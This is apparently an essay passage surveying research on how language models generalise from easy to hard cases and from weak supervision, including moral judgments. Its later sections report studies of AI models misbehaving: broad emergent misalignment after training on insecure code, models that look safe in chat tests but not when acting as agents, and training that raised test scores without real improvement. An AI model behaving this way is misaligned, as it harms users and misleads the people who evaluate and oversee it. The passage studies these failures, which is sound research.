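Early experiments on *easy-to-hard generalisation* were encouraging. Peter Hase and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, using seven measures of difficulty, including the school grade a question was meant for. Training on easy questions usually produced 70 to 100 percent of the improvement that training on hard ones did. Zhiqing Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained a reward model on competition mathematics problems from the lowest three of five difficulty levels, then used it to choose among 1,024 attempted solutions to each test problem. This gave the right answer to 52.5 percent of a test set that covered all five levels.

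*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) had already reported a limit with chess puzzles, taken from a website that rates each one by how well human players do against it. Models trained only on very easy puzzles, rated 800 or below, improved on the average puzzle. Training on easy puzzles often helped with puzzles rated up to about 1,500, but on those rated 2,000 or more the models did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse. Training may mostly bring out what a model already knows, which could explain the contrast with Hase's results. An easy science question can prompt a model to use its knowledge of science, but an easy puzzle may not prepare it for a long combination of moves.

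Burns and colleagues also ran experiments that help explain why a developer might leave out unreliable judgments altogether. They trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, which stood in for fallible people, and measured how much this training closed the gap in accuracy between the two. If the weak model is right 60 percent of the time, and the strong model would be right 80 percent of the time after training on correct answers but is right 70 percent of the time after training on the weak model's answers, the training has closed half the gap.

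When the weak answers contained random errors, the strong model could become much more accurate than its training data. Errors it could easily predict did more harm. In one test, the researchers included the weak model's answer in every question, so that the strong model could copy it. The share of the gap that the strong model closed fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent. Brochures that mislead everyone in the same direction would therefore also be a problem for a language model.

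### Choosing which answers to trust

Burns and colleagues tried to filter out bad answers by keeping only the 5 to 20 percent about which the weak model was most confident. This helped when about 60 percent of the model's answers were right, but no longer helped when 70 to 80 percent were.

A newer method, described in *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), does better. It trains a small network to predict from a weak model's internal activity whether that model's answer is right. The network learns from questions with known answers, which can be easier than the questions that matter. It then scores the weak model's answers to new questions, and a stronger model trains on the highest-scoring answers.

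In one experiment, the network learned from a widely used set of mathematics problems and then selected solutions to harder ones. The weak model got only 4 percent of problems right on the AIME, a difficult American school competition. A stronger model scored 10.9 percent on the AIME before training and 22.0 percent after training on the selected solutions. It scored 19.6 percent when trained without the trust scores and 22.9 percent when trained on correct solutions. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on the weak model's solutions, even without selection, and selection closed most of the remaining gap to training on correct solutions.

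This result is encouraging for premise 2 because the network identified reliable answers without an answer key for the new problems. But it needed an answer key for the old ones, and it worked less well when the format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. Practised human skills had a similar weakness. To select reliable value judgments this way, a developer would first need a set of value judgments known to be right.

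A model can also score well on a small trusted set by memorising it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learned from few problems or from unreliable rewards. Some gradually improved on the training problems and on new ones at the same time. Others quickly reached their highest training score but had mostly memorised the problems. A high score on the trusted cases can therefore be a poor sign of how a model will do on other cases.

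### Rules that agree on the easy cases

The ambiguity in the worker's train journeys also arises in language models. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when a question contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In an addition task, for example, the model treated a sum as correct for Bob if its first digit was one too high. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions.

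In those questions, the correct answer and the answer the model would give were the same, so the probe could have learned to detect either. But when the researchers tested the probes on the hardest quarter of Bob's questions, the best method mostly tracked the truth, recovering 75 percent of the difference between untruthful and truthful performance. A network's existing structure can therefore lead it to the intended rule even when the examples fit both rules.

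Training on judgments people can make reliably can also teach a model the wrong rule. A reward model that Clymer and colleagues trained on programming problems picked the better answer to questions about American history 84 percent of the time. But reward models trained on ordinary requests often favoured a disobedient answer when the request mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying, which suggests they had not learned to recognise when an answer follows instructions. In training, the answers that followed instructions had also sounded like a typical person on the internet, and the models had apparently learned to favour something closer to that. Even the best of seven training methods did about as well as guessing, or worse, on 6 of the 15 hardest tests.

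In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found similar failures when they tested easy-to-hard training. They trained a probe on statements that one number is larger than another, hoping it would learn to detect truth in general. They then used it and several other methods to identify which political statements were factually correct. Nearly all the methods, including this one, sorted the statements more by political leaning than by accuracy. A broader set of easy examples made little difference in preliminary tests on mathematics.

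The same probe did much better at detecting malicious computer commands. With the larger of two models, it scored a safe sequence of commands higher than a malicious one 87 percent of the time. No other method exceeded 75 percent when at least 99 percent of its training examples were safe. With the smaller model, the probe ranked the safe sequence higher only 67 percent of the time. Easy examples can evidently be a good basis for hard judgments, but it is difficult to predict when they will be.

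### Hard questions without an answer key

In all these experiments, the researchers could check the hard answers. If a model trained on school arithmetic fails at university mathematics, someone can tell by marking its work. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) contrasts mathematics and code with ethical deliberation, which has no correct answer for a program to check against.

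Suppose two assistants were both trained on sound, simple financial advice, such as choosing the cheaper of two otherwise identical pension funds. One recommends that the office worker save 8 percent of their pay, and the other recommends 15 percent. An expert can check the calculation if the assistants disagree about what a fund will be worth, but there may be no fact to check if they disagree about how to weigh restaurant meals now against comfort at 80.

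A model's confidence may not show which kind of question it is answering. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to happen, such as typical liberal and conservative positions. A good method should score the mathematics confidently and give the political claims intermediate scores. Some methods distinguished right solutions from wrong ones well, but all scored the political claims about as confidently as the mathematics.

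Clymer and colleagues suggest predicting how a model will handle questions nobody can check from how it handles similar shifts where the answers are known, as engineers test aircraft parts in wind tunnels. This would help with values only if models generalise about values in much the same way as they generalise about facts. There is some reason for doubt even in ordinary conversation. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained the same small model in different ways, using 5,000 prompts each time:

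| Training | Mathematics problems right | Win rate in open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, rewarded for correct answers | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Conversation, scored by a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on conversation helped with mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but the reverse was not true. Another model judged the quality of the conversations, and the test did not measure anyone's values. Still, good results on tasks with an answer key did not reliably predict good results on tasks without one.

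Models may not need many human judgments if they have already learned the relevant concepts from text. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) have a model label examples itself. Their algorithm searches for labels that are consistent with one another and that the model can predict each from the rest. Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones on tests of mathematics and common misconceptions. For judging which answers were helpful and harmless, it worked better than training on labels from paid raters.

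*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied the algorithm to moral judgments. Models trained on the algorithm's labels did as well as or better than models trained on human labels. But benchmarks of moral judgment measure agreement with verdicts people have already given, so this result shows that models have absorbed common moral opinions. It doesn't show what those opinions imply where people have no verdict to give.

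Wen and colleagues also found a case where the method fails. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun and asked the model to judge which of two poems was better. It did no better than chance, as they expected, because mentioning the sun is not part of the general idea of a good poem. The value of the worker's five free hours is also partly personal, so a model might correctly predict how most people feel about free time and still be wrong about this worker.

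Without an answer key, developers may be tempted to reward consistency or good arguments. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested this approach with 156 dilemmas from classic novels. They used a logic program to confirm that each dilemma contained two duties and that nobody could fulfil both. A small model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma, compared them in pairs and received a reward for those it judged best.

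After training, reversing the order of the options in morally ambiguous cases changed the model's verdict 6.6 percent of the time, down from 14.3. But its verdicts still favored whoever was telling the story about as often as before, and it accepted misleading framings slightly more often. Its accuracy at picking the intended moral of a fable from five options fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent. The researchers could see this decline because the fables have an answer key of a sort, whereas on the dilemmas alone the model would have looked more decisive.

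### Good conduct in unfamiliar situations

Almost everyone agrees on some questions of value. People may disagree about how much to save, but they agree that an AI system should not sabotage its user's work. Researchers can therefore put a model in a situation unlike anything in its training and check whether it behaves well.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported experiments of this kind on older versions of its model Claude. They trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, then tested how it acted when it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Its rate of misbehaviour fell almost to zero. Training models on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training them on documents about Anthropic's written account of how Claude should act and why. Training a model on cases that closely resembled the test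 improved its test score, but separate audits of its behaviour showed no such improvement.

These results support the hope that judgments in one kind of situation can guide conduct in another. They also suggest that making the training cases resemble the hard ones is not always best. But they are weaker evidence about learning from easy cases, because the comparison was between types of training, and an ethical dilemma is not a simple decision. The test was unfamiliar to the model, but people could still recognise misbehaviour in it, and learning not to misbehave in a strange situation is different from working out what someone should want there.

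*SIGMA* (2026) reports a similar effect. A model trained on dilemmas that it answered in a single reply, and was then tested on tasks that required it to act over many steps. On one test, its rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 79.1 percent to 3.8 percent after training on example answers, and to 9.0 percent after training on rewards. Training on an existing set of carefully chosen safety examples reduced the rate only to 27.2 percent. *SIGMA*'s training used a written specification of good behaviour, and it generalised best when the specification explained its principles.

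Explanations may help because a model can draw several different lessons from examples alone. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a case in which researchers trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, which suggested a different reason for writing it, most of this wider effect disappeared.

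*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that there is still dispute over why such narrow training has such broad effects. In one model, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the effect to a pattern of internal activity that was present before the training. Suppressing this pattern during training reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. If methods like this prove reliable, developers could influence how a model generalizes from its examples without writing the rule down.

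Good behaviour often fails to spread in the same way. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares models trained to imitate a safe agent with models trained to imitate one that ignored safety. Both learned their training tasks about equally easily, but the safe behaviour was considerably harder to carry over to new tasks. The paper attributes this partly to the complicated way the right precautions depend on the task. Deleting old files, for instance, can be routine in one job and disastrous in another. The paper concludes that more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough.

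*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a study in which researchers applied standard training on human feedback to a misaligned model. The model then behaved well in chat tests but not in tasks where it had to act. A developer who tested it only in chat, where people's judgments are easiest to collect, would have thought the training had worked.

Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits with *Teaching Claude Why*, which found that some training carries over much better than other training. Lindsey was explaining his team's research priorities, not reporting an experiment on easy and hard cases, so his remark does not show that difficulty causes the failures.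 But it is a reason not to assume that a model will apply a sound judgment wherever it is relevant. People can at least see the sabotage when a model fails to carry over a rule against it, but if the model fails to carry over what the worker cares about, its advice to save 15 percent may look perfectly reasonable.
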